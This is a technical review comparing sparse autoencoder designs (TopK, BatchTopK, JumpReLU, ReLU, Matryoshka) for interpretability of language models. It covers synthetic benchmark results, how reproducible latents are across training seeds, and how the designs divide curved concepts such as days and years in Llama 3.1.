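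Linear probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent concepts had a mean F1 of 0.974, higher than even the best autoencoder. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their concepts but produced more false positives, so no setting matched the probes.

### Why JumpReLU and BatchTopK come out nearly equal

JumpReLU and BatchTopK had almost identical F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25, and were close on the other two measures. One likely reason is that their trained encoders have the same form, except that JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent.

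Separate thresholds should help most when concepts differ widely in strength. In SynthSAEBench, the average strength of a concept, when present, ranges only from 5.0 for the most frequent to 4.0 for the rarest, so one threshold suits nearly all of them. BatchTopK's encoder biases may also partly substitute for separate thresholds, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these biases varied much more than JumpReLU's in Gemma 2 2B.

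SynthSAEBench also may not test L0 values high enough to show where the designs differ. It stops at 45, not far above the true L0 of 34, and JumpReLU's advantage in sparse probing on Gemma appeared only at high L0.

On these data, the choice of loss affected the quality of the latents more than the choice between the BatchTopK and JumpReLU activation functions. Matryoshka and BatchTopK autoencoders share an activation function but differ in their loss, and their latents differed more in quality than those of BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

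### Why better reconstruction can go with worse latents

Matching Pursuit reconstructed the data best but learned some of the worst latents. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 and kept L0 at 25. With fewer dimensions, the concepts' directions overlap more, which makes the data harder to decompose. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit explained more variance even though its recovery and F1 fell, while the other designs explained less variance.

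The team concludes that Matching Pursuit fits the accidental overlaps between directions. After the first few picks, what remains of the activation vector is largely a sum of concepts that have no latent. In a crowded space, some unrelated latent will point partly towards that remainder. The next search will select that latent, and activating it lowers the error even though its concept is absent. An ordinary encoder scores every latent once, from the original vector, so it has less opportunity to fit these overlaps.

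Mixing has a similar effect in the other designs. Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1. They also raised explained variance in all of these designs except Matryoshka, where dead latents seem to have interfered. Absorption also improves reconstruction when the number of active latents is fixed. In both cases, the error falls because the autoencoder exploits a regularity in the data that does not correspond to a single concept. Matryoshka training gives up some reconstruction accuracy to make the early latents useful on their own.

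The synthetic data may favour the Matryoshka design, however. The generator makes parent concepts at least as frequent as their children, and a loss that favours common concepts in the early latents benefits most from this arrangement. Karvonen and colleagues found the same combination of better latents and slightly worse reconstruction in Gemma 2 2B, so the advantage does not depend entirely on the synthetic trees. But nobody knows how deep a language model's hierarchies are or how strongly its concepts are correlated, so the benchmark's values for both are guesses.

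Every concept in SynthSAEBench is also represented by a single direction and varies only in strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present this as a minimum test, reasoning that a design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real network. Passing it would not show whether a design can recover concepts that lie along a curve, such as the days of the week.

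## Repeated training runs on GPT-2: which latents come back

An experimenter without a list of GPT-2's true concepts can still retrain the same autoencoder from different random starting weights and see which latents reappear. Any comparison of designs needs this baseline. If two TopK runs differ in a quarter of their latents, a TopK run and a JumpReLU run will probably differ in at least as many, even if the activation function has no effect.

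### Separating the design from the seed

Suppose training draws latents from a large pool of candidate directions. Design A learns candidate $c$ in a share $p_c$ of its runs, design B learns it in a share $q_c$, and every dictionary has $M$ latents. On average, two runs of A have $\sum p_c^2$ latents in common, two runs of B have $\sum q_c^2$, and a run of A and a run of B have $\sum p_c q_c$. Dividing by $M$ gives the match rates $R_{AA}$, $R_{BB}$ and $R_{AB}$, and these satisfy

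$$\frac{R_{AA} + R_{BB}}{2} - R_{AB} = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_c (p_c - q_c)^2$$

The right side is zero only if both designs learn every candidate equally often, so the left side measures the effect of the design with seed noise removed. For example, if two runs of the same design match on 75% of latents and runs of different designs match on 60%, the design accounts for 15 percentage points of the 40% mismatch and seed noise accounts for the other 25. The 60% figure alone would not separate the two, so a comparison needs at least two runs of each design. The formula is only a guide, because real latents vary continuously and do not come from a fixed list.

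### Ninety-six runs of one design

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. Each saw a billion tokens of web text in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights. The team took one run as the anchor and searched the other 95 for each of its latents, counting a match when the nearest decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7. The estimated reappearance probability of latent $i$ is

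$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for latent } i}{95}$$

They call a latent stable if its probability of reappearing in another run is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The average probability was about 0.75, so two TopK runs typically share three quarters of their latents. The remaining 38% of latents must therefore reappear in about 60% of runs on average.

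The same procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights produced far fewer stable latents, so the recurrence depends on what the model learned in training. Automatically generated explanations did not reveal this difference, because many latents from the random model also received explanations that scored well.

Unstable latents tend to matter less than stable ones and to be active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44%. Their explanations mostly concerned spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro", while stable latents more often tracked phrases such as "no longer" or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. The team also removed latents at random, taking four unstable ones for every stable one to make up for their lower frequency. Removing the unstable ones still had much less effect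 on reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. Two dictionaries can therefore differ in many latents and still share most of what matters for reconstruction.

Longer training at first reduced the share of latents that were unstable, but the share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. The layer made a larger difference. In a separate set of TopK runs with the same width, 21.9% of latents were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3.1% at layer 10.

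### Stability and reconstruction in five designs

Gerasimov's team repeated the measurement for other designs at the same layer and width. HierarchicalTopK, the only new one, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance (%) | Unstable (%) | Stable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6 | 0.6 | 76.4 |
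| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6 | 2.8 | 71.6 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 3.4 | 62.0 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2 | 3.8 | 60.2 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 5.3 | 61.9 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 9.8 | 52.2 |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2 | 11.8 | 49.9 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2 | 9.7 | 52.3 |

At an L0 near 60, ReLU autoencoders had almost no unstable latents, but they explained about six percentage points less variance than TopK. The team describes this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. Worse reconstruction cannot fully explain the stability, because ReLU at an L0 of 91 and TopK at an L0 of 32 explained nearly the same variance, and ReLU still had about a ninth as many unstable latents. Similarly, JumpReLU at an L0 of 93 and TopK at an L0 of 80 both explained 90.2% of the variance, but 3.8% of JumpReLU's latents were unstable, compared with 11.8% of TopK's.

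TopK and BatchTopK were almost equally stable. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that instability comes mainly from the fixed limit on active latents, whether it applies to each token or to a whole batch. The shape of the boundaries seems to matter little, since TopK's boundaries depend on competition between latents and BatchTopK's, after training, do not. BatchTopK and JumpReLU differed in stability even though they have nearly the same kind of encoder after training. JumpReLU is the only one of the three trained with a sparsity penalty. The team describes its JumpReLU penalty as similar to L1, whereas the original JumpReLU penalty counts active latents, so the JumpReLU results may not apply to the original design.

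The measurements have some unexplained variation. Another table in the same paper gives 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable for what appears to be the same TopK setting, a difference of 7.5 points in the stable share. ReLU's lead is much larger than this discrepancy, but JumpReLU's ten-point lead in stable latents is not much larger. JumpReLU's lower unstable share is more reliable. The order of the designs stayed the same when the team varied the cosine threshold.

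Good reconstruction is possible with fewer unstable latents. The team pooled latents from several TopK runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief training on about two million tokens, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK autoencoder and had fewer unstable latents. This method requires training several autoencoders first, so it does not show that a single run can avoid the trade-off.

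### How a penalty can settle the choice of directions

A small example shows how a sparsity penalty could make runs agree. Suppose two concepts lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together. One dictionary has a latent along each concept, and another has latents at (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87), which point 30 degrees outside the two axes. The tilted pair can still reconstruct (1, 0) exactly, with activations of 1.73 and 1.

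| Cost of reconstructing (1, 0) | Aligned pair | Tilted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations, as in L1 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Number of active latents | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error, TopK with $k = 1$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| Squared error, TopK with $k = 2$ | 0 | 0 |

With $k = 2$, TopK's loss is zero for both pairs and for every symmetrical pair between them, so the starting weights determine which one training finds. Penalising either the L1 norm or the number of active latents favours the aligned pair, but TopK favours it only when $k = 1$. In a language model, many concepts share the $k$ places, so using two latents where one would do leaves less room for the others and raises the loss. This effect shrinks as $k$ grows, because the extra places go to less important concepts.

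The effect of $k$ fits this account. In the GPT-2 runs, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 more than doubled the share of unstable latents. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement between seeds at higher $k$ on Pythia-160M. They conclude that absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence, because absorption decreases as more latents become active, but disagreement between seeds increases.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) extended the range of $k$ on Pythia-70M, a smaller model in the same family. The study trained three TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents at each $k$ and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. The stable share was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and only 3% at $k = 256$. Most latents at $k = 256$ were dead, but even among those that still fired regularly, only about 16% were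 stable. At this setting, the number of active latents is half the number of dimensions in the activation vectors (512), which leaves much freedom in choosing directions. These percentages are not comparable with the 96-run results, because matching in two runs out of two is easier than matching in 91 out of 95.

Latents that recur across runs are not necessarily correct. An L0 that is too low pushes every run to blend correlated concepts, so the runs may all learn the same blends. ReLU autoencoders were the most stable on GPT-2, but they showed the most absorption in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison on Gemma 2 2B.

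### Subspaces that recur when single latents do not

In the example, training could settle on many pairs of latents, but all the pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2. They took the decoder directions of all unstable latents in one run and found the axes along which these directions varied most. They measured how much of the unstable directions from other runs lay in the space spanned by these axes. This space captured nearly as much of them as of the directions from the original run. A linear classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions also worked almost as well on another run. Unstable latents thus occupy similar regions in every run, although their individual directions change.

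These regions are large. The team measured effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions uses. For samples of equal size, it was about 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 81% for stable ones. A random subspace covering 65% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 65% of a direction's squared length, so two such regions overlap considerably by chance. The close agreement between the curves within and across runs is better evidence than the overlap alone, but a shared region of about 500 dimensions is much less specific than a shared plane.

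To test whether a shared subspace could cause instability, the team built a synthetic dataset from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 80 of them generic and 20 in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight directions, and the team trained TopK autoencoders with $k = 8$ from several seeds. Latents for the generic directions came back in almost every run and closely matched the true ones. Latents for the directions in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25 and matched the true ones poorly, although the subspace they spanned was more similar between runs than expected by chance.

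Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain the 0.25. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees on either side, so a single random direction in the plane matches another about a quarter of the time. If a run had 20 latents spread around the plane, at least one would almost always be close enough to match. The autoencoders must therefore have placed few latents in the plane or given them substantial components outside it. The experiment shows that crowding many concepts into a small subspace can make latents unstable, but the team does not claim that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way. Another possible source is curved concepts, each tiled by several latents.

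Because the subspace is shared, some latents may also seem stable only because they lie in a crowded region and match a neighbour by accident. Lim and colleagues found that latents close to others in their own dictionary were indeed more likely to recur, the reverse of what they had expected. But when they compared activations on the same text, stable latents and their matches were active on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at $k = 64$. The correlation with the second-best match was 0.03 or less. This suggests that a stable latent's receptive field recurs along with its direction, at least on ordinary text. The test covered only TopK autoencoders, and all were trained on data in the same order, which probably makes runs easier to match.

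### Lower agreement under a stricter test

Paulo and Belrose reported much less agreement in 2025. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. The two shared only 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

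These numbers are compatible with the 75% for GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose required both encoders and decoders to match, whereas the GPT-2 study compared only decoders. They also used dictionaries at least twice as wide, which lowers agreement.

Many unshared latents were still easy to interpret. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other run had an unrelated explanation. A single run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run finds.

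Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for ReLU and gated autoencoders than for TopK on GPT-2, even when they controlled for sparsity. They also cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which ReLU autoencoders shared over 90% of their latents, although those dictionaries were smaller. The later GPT-2 study produced the same ranking as Paulo and Belrose, but Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion.

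### Why another comparison ranked TopK first

Song and colleagues argue that TopK autoencoders can learn consistent dictionaries, starting from a uniqueness theorem. The theorem covers dictionaries in which different lists of activations with at most $k$ non-zero entries always give different reconstructions. If two such dictionaries both reconstruct the data perfectly with at most $k$ active latents per input, and the data contain enough combinations of latents, then the dictionaries are the same except for the order and scale of their latents.

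They tested this on synthetic data with 16 true directions in eight dimensions, three of them active in each input. TopK autoencoders with 16 latents and $k = 3$ had a mean correlation coefficient of 0.97 with the true dictionary, against 0.63 for the standard ReLU design, but TopK had the advantage of being given the correct $k$. In another experiment with eight active directions, recovery was best at $k = 8$ and worsened at lower and higher values, more sharply at lower ones. Matching the number of latents to the number of true directions also helped. When TopK autoencoders had 160 latents for 80 true directions, they recovered the true directions well (0.95), but agreement between runs was only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same direction and different runs used different ones.

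None of these conditions holds for a language model. The TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 left about 11% of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows the right $k$ or width. The theorem's guarantee also requires $k\binom{M}{k}^2$ suitable examples, which is 940,800 for the toy dictionary and about $10^{133}$ for 16,384 latents with $k = 20$. The toy autoencoders did well with 50,000 examples, so the number the theorem requires is sufficient but not necessary. Even so, the theorem gives little reason to expect unique dictionaries in practice.

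The language-model comparison is therefore the more important evidence. Song's team trained seven sparse autoencoder designs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and three seeds, and on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and two seeds. The scores are mean correlation coefficients between runs.

| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
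| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-annealing | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The TopK results here are compatible with those on GPT-2. About 83% of matched TopK pairs on Pythia had a cosine similarity above 0.58, and 75% on GPT-2 were above 0.7. The results conflict for ReLU, which was the least stable design on both models here but the most stable on GPT-2.

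The different measures cannot explain this conflict. On GPT-2, 81% of ReLU latents had a match in at least 95% of runs, so at least 77% matched in an average pair of runs. Even if each of those matches had a cosine of 0.7 and all other latents scored zero, the average would be 0.54, still above the 0.47 that Song and colleagues found on Pythia. One-to-one pairing could lower the average slightly, but it barely changed the matches in the GPT-2 study's TopK runs. Width cannot explain the conflict either, because both studies used 16,384 latents on 768-dimensional activation vectors. The known $k$ matters only for the toy result.

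The training settings are a more likely cause. Song's team chose the setting with the highest agreement for each design instead of comparing the designs at equal L0. On Pythia, this was $k = 20$ for TopK, the smallest value tried, and the largest penalty tried for ReLU. A stronger penalty might have raised ReLU's score. The limited range of penalties cannot be the whole explanation, because on Gemma the best ReLU penalty was in the middle of the range and ReLU still came last.

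Dead latents probably account for much of the rest. A latent that never fires has no reason to point in the same direction in two runs, but it still counts towards the average. Song and colleagues found more dead or nearly dead latents in the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries on Pythia than in the TopK and gated ones, which matches the order of the dictionaries' scores. If live ReLU latents agreed as well as TopK latents and dead ones had a cosine of about 0.1 with their partners, a dictionary that was about half dead would score 0.47. The GPT-2 study's description of its general training set-up includes an auxiliary loss that retrains dead latents. Its dictionaries were also trained on twice as many tokens, and agreement was still rising for some designs when the Pythia runs ended.

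Gated autoencoders support this explanation. Like ReLU autoencoders, they train with an L1 penalty, but they had few dead latents and scored 0.74 on Pythia. JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia and 0.74 on Gemma, so a design's rank can also depend on the model and the training run. But none of these studies trained ReLU autoencoders with and without a remedy for dead latents at equal L0, so the explanation remains an inference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes a similar problem with comparisons of gated and TopK autoencoders. The comparisons differ in how they match width, measure reconstruction and treat dead latents.

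Reporting live latents separately would make such results easier to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as alive only if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1. This filter removes latents whose weights collapsed during training, but a latent that passes it can still be inactive.

### Matching latents across designs

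All the results so far compare training runs of the same design, so they measure how reproducible each design is. Two equally reproducible designs could still learn entirely different latents. For example, TopK and BatchTopK have identical scores on GPT-2, but this does not show that their dictionaries match. A search found no studies that count matches between TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries at equal L0.

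The closest experiment is in an appendix to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders on the same activations from a Qwen2.5 model. It compared only the latents that reinforcement learning had strengthened most. Among the first three designs, the average nearest cosine similarity between latents was about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched each other at 0.81 but hardly matched those of the first three. But the TopK autoencoder had 32 active latents per token, while ReLU and JumpReLU had more than 5,000, so sparsity alone could explain the split. Without a second seed of each design, nobody can tell how much of the difference among the first three is due to chance.

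Oozeer and colleagues compared BatchTopK with their variants, which limit the latents that may compete in each batch. The average nearest cosine between their latents was about 0.72. In Song's comparison, two BatchTopK runs on the same language model scored 0.77, but with a different matching rule and settings. If the two figures were comparable, most of the apparent difference between BatchTopK and the variants would be normal variation between seeds.

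A direct test of TopK against JumpReLU would need to train several seeds of each at the same L0 and width, and handle dead latents the same way. It would also have to compare the tokens on which latents are active, because the two designs might divide a concept in similar places but reconstruct it with different decoder directions.

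## Days and years in Llama 3.1: how five designs divide a curve

In most of the synthetic tests so far, each concept was a direction or a separate cluster. Temperature, age and the calendar year fit neither description, because each takes many values in a fixed order. Language models often represent such values along a curve in activation space, with 20 degrees between 10 and 30. Researchers call this curve a manifold. Each latent adds only a straight direction, so a dictionary needs several latents to reproduce a curve, and the dictionary's design may affect how the latents divide it.

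### Spanning a circle or tiling it

A circle, for example, takes up two dimensions because no straight line contains it, even though one number, the angle, fixes a point on it. Two perpendicular latents could reproduce every point if activations could be negative. With non-negative activations, four latents pointing right, left, up and down can reproduce the circle, and two of them are active at almost every point. These four latents span the circle, but a dictionary can also tile it with many latents that are each active on a short arc.

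In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1. They compared dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 latents. With more latents, each fired on a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly. The loss levelled off only when the circle had dozens of latents.

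A short calculation shows how this gain depends on the sparsity rule. Place $n$ latents evenly around the circle. The cheapest exact reconstruction of a point uses the latents on either side of it, and the average sum of their activations is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

If only one latent may be active, the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n}$$

| Latents | Sum of activations, exact reconstruction | Squared error, one active | Squared error, two active |
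|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.006 | 0 |

An L1 penalty falls by 17% when the number of latents rises from 4 to 8, and by another 5% from 8 to 24. Tiling helps TopK with $k = 1$ much more, but it doesn't help with $k = 2$ because four latents already give a perfect reconstruction. With a penalty on the number of active latents, tiling is better once one latent is so accurate that adding a second would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error. These figures assume the best activations for each point, which a trained encoder may not be able to compute.

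Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove more general results. Suppose a concept varies in all directions within a $d$-dimensional subspace, at a distance $t$ from the origin, and at most $k < d$ latents may be active. To keep every error below $\varepsilon$, the number of latents must be at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

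where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent, halving the permitted error doubles this minimum. Once $k$ reaches $d$, $d$ latents are enough if their activations can have either sign. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that, for a small enough L1 penalty, adding a direction to a complete set of perpendicular ones lowers the expected loss, although the original set could already reproduce everything. They do not extend this second result to TopK.

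### Varying strength and the cost to rare concepts

Real concepts also vary in strength, which changes an activation vector's distance from the origin. When Michaud and colleagues let this distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, as expected if the latents spanned the space with one positive and one negative latent along each axis. JumpReLU and ReLU autoencoders gave similar curves whether the distance was fixed or varied. The JumpReLU autoencoders also used a penalty other than L1, so neither the activation function nor the penalty seems to have mattered much here.

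The shape of the boundaries probably explains why tiling stopped. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent has a flat boundary, which must miss the origin to cut off less than half of a circle centered there. The line $x_1 = 0.8$ cuts off 74 degrees of a circle of radius 1 and 133 degrees of a circle of radius 2, but misses a circle of radius 0.5. Only a line through the origin cuts every circle at the same angles, and a latent with that boundary covers half of each circle. If an even number of these latents are equally spaced around the circle, an exact reconstruction has an average L1 penalty of 1.27 times the radius, whether there are 4 latents or 24.

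TopK latents without individual biases are active on cones, which cover the same angles at every distance. TopK with a small $k$ might therefore keep tiling where ReLU and JumpReLU stop, but Michaud et al. did not test this.

Tiling can also use up latents that rarer concepts need. The team models training as a division of $N$ latents among concepts. If concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and has loss $L_i(n_i)$ when it receives $n_i$ latents, the best division minimises

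$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Adding another latent for a common curve may reduce the total loss more than adding the first latent for a rare concept. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and each concept's loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. If $\beta < \alpha$, the number of concepts that receive any latents grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the total number of latents. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide represents five times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single common manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million concepts.

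It is unclear whether real autoencoders behave this way. Michaud's team infers an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, but the slopes it measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make $\alpha$ negative under its own formula. The geometry of the dictionaries shows little sign of dense tiling. If 24 latents were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would have a cosine of 0.97. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, some Gemma Scope dictionaries had only 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour closer than that. In the one dictionary where the team examined these pairs, the neighbour was always dead. Many of the live latents in the pairs fired on single digits or letters, so training may have started to tile a curve and then stopped.

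### Capture, shattering and dilution

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied many curves at once, first in synthetic data and then in a language model. They model an activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) describes in plain language the three ways latents can represent a manifold.

| Regime | Number of latents for the manifold | Latents active at one point |
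|---|---|---|
| Capture | about as many as its dimensions | the whole group |
| Shattering | many more | one or a few, replaced by others further along |
| Dilution | many more | several, overlapping with those at other points |

Here a manifold's dimensions are the ones it takes up in activation space, so a circle counts as two. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Formally, a fixed group $S$ of latents captures a manifold at precision $\varepsilon$ if it can reproduce every point on it without help from the others:

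$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The point $x$ is measured from a fixed offset, which the bias supplies.

The team proves a theorem about when capture must occur. Suppose a manifold lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace $V$, and the dictionary contains $k$ latents that span $V$. If no two latents in the dictionary are too similar and the full reconstruction is accurate, those $k$ latents do nearly all the work:

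$$\mathrm{span}\{d_i : i \in S\} = V, \quad |d_i \cdot d_j| \le \mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}, \quad \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert \le \eta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i \Big\rVert \le C\eta$$

The constant $C$ depends on $\mu$ and $k$. When latents overlap this little, two different sparse descriptions cannot both be accurate, so the autoencoder has to use the group that spans $V$. The theorem assumes that such a group exists, so it does not show that training will find one. It also assumes that the activations come from a greedy search rather than the trained encoder.

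The theorem's conditions are hard to meet with non-negative activations. For a circle, every pair of latents must have an absolute cosine below 1/3. But with non-negative activations, covering a circle centred on zero takes at least three directions in its plane, and among any three directions in a plane, some pair has an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. The theorem therefore applies only if an offset moves the circle to where two latents can both stay positive.

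The synthetic test used 48 manifolds, made from six versions each of eight shapes, such as circles, spheres, tori and helices. Each test input was the sum of points from four manifolds, in a space of 128 dimensions. The team trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and $k$ from 3 to 25. To test for capture, it picked the $n$ latents whose directions best explained a manifold, switched off the rest, and measured the explained variance:

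$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert m - \hat{m}_n \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert m - \bar{m} \rVert^2}$$

Here $m$ is the manifold's true contribution to an input, $\bar{m}$ is its average, and $\hat{m}_n$ is the reconstruction from the chosen latents. A score near 1 when $n$ equals the manifold's dimension indicates that the latents capture the manifold.

Capture was best near $k = 4$. Tiling dominated at low $k$ and dilution at high $k$. Even the best setting probably left many manifolds incomplete, because the shapes average 2.6 dimensions and four of them need about ten coordinates. The groups of latents that fired together were cleanest at a $k$ of about 8 to 16, which is closer to ten. The sweep used only TopK, so it shows how $k$ affects the division of a curve but does not compare designs.

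### Five designs at layer 19

The main experiment did compare designs. The team trained L1 (ReLU), JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For all designs except L1, the target L0 was 64, 128 or 256, while the L1 autoencoders used penalty weights of 0.03 to 0.1. The main analysis kept only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. By the scores in the appendix, 16 of the 25 passed:

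| Design | Trained | Passed | Widths of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5 | 2 | both 65,536 |
| JumpReLU | 6 | 4 | one 32,768, three 65,536 |
| TopK | 5 | 3 | all 32,768 |
| BatchTopK | 4 | 3 | all 32,768 |
| Matryoshka | 5 | 4 | two of each |

The cut-off removed poor autoencoders, but every L1 dictionary that passed is twice as wide as every TopK one, so a difference between them could come from width. Sparsity is not matched either, since the appendix lists penalty weights for the L1 autoencoders but no L0. The wide autoencoder with the strongest L1 penalty explained the most variance, 96%, although a stronger penalty normally reduces the variance explained.

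The team collected activation vectors for nine concepts, including days, years, colours, temperature and age, and repeated the capture test. Explained variance rose as the test allowed more latents and levelled off only well above the manifold's dimension, which the team classifies as dilution. The results are averaged over concepts and designs, so they show that dilution is common but not whether JumpReLU dilutes a curve more than TopK does.

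Dalili and Mahdavi found a similar spread in an existing autoencoder for Mistral 7B. They selected 77 latents that responded to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the selected latents' total activation on those names.

### The days of the week

For the days of the week, the team did show each design separately. It sampled points in the three dimensions where activation vectors for the days varied most, ran each autoencoder on them, and coloured each point by its most active latent. Latents specialised in particular days. The regions also reflected the shapes Hindupur and colleagues had predicted: TopK divided the space by angle, and L1 divided it with flat boundaries. The team describes the patterns for only these two designs. JumpReLU, and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, should look more like L1, because their latents are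 also active on half-spaces.

The visual comparison colours each point by its most active latent, so it shows where one latent overtakes another but not everywhere a latent is active. Two L1 latents may both be active across a wide region, but each point there shows only the more active one. This hides the overlap that defines dilution and makes the designs look more like a clean tiling than they are.

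The days may not form a continuous curve. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a ring through the average activation vectors for the seven days in the same Llama model. They moved activation vectors around the ring at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly between days, so the days acted more like seven separate states than points on a continuous curve. When they moved the vectors at layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother.

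Gupta's team also looked for inputs that fall between two days. Changing the time in sentences such as "It was 3 pm on Monday" moved the activation vector around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Sentences that left it unclear which of two days was meant moved the vector towards the centre, along the line from the centre to one of the days. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the vectors for all seven days together. After the team removed that shift, the vectors formed seven clusters with few vectors between them.

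If layer 19 works the same way, a latent that fires only on Monday represents a real unit and does not break up a curve. In the same experiments, when sentences varied both the time and the day, clock time was the largest source of variation, and it lay almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. Goodfire's sentences about days also varied the time, so one of the three dimensions in its picture may represent time of day.

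### Years and their last digits

Years test tiling better than days because there are many more of them. The team used 199 years, whose activation vectors lie roughly on a helix, and plotted the ten most relevant latents in each autoencoder. Their activations rose and fell smoothly along the curve, and neighbouring latents overlapped. Most autoencoders learned some latents that fired every ten years, following the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade, so these latents are not evidence of a difference between designs.

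A helix could explain the repeating latents. Suppose one turn takes ten years, so that the first two coordinates of year $t$ are $x_1 = \cos(2\pi t/10)$ and $x_2 = \sin(2\pi t/10)$, and the third rises steadily. A latent that activates when $x_1 > 0.8$ is active within about one year of every multiple of ten, such as 1989 to 1991 and 1999 to 2001. A flat boundary across the helix's axis separates later years from earlier ones, but it cannot isolate the 1990s. Isolating a decade requires the model's curve to bend in further dimensions or several latents to work together.

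Temperature is divided more simply. Goodfire describes two latents that fire at opposite ends of the scale, one labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other for extreme heat.

An appendix compares the learned latents across designs. Their decoder directions aligned only weakly, and their activations on random text aligned only slightly better. But on inputs from a single manifold, their activations had very similar geometry. This resembles the subspaces that recurred across seeds in GPT-2 when individual latents did not. The similar geometry is partly guaranteed, because two autoencoders that reconstruct a curve accurately must both preserve its shape. The paper reports no comparison between seeds of one design, so the weak alignment of directions could come from chance as well as from the activation function.

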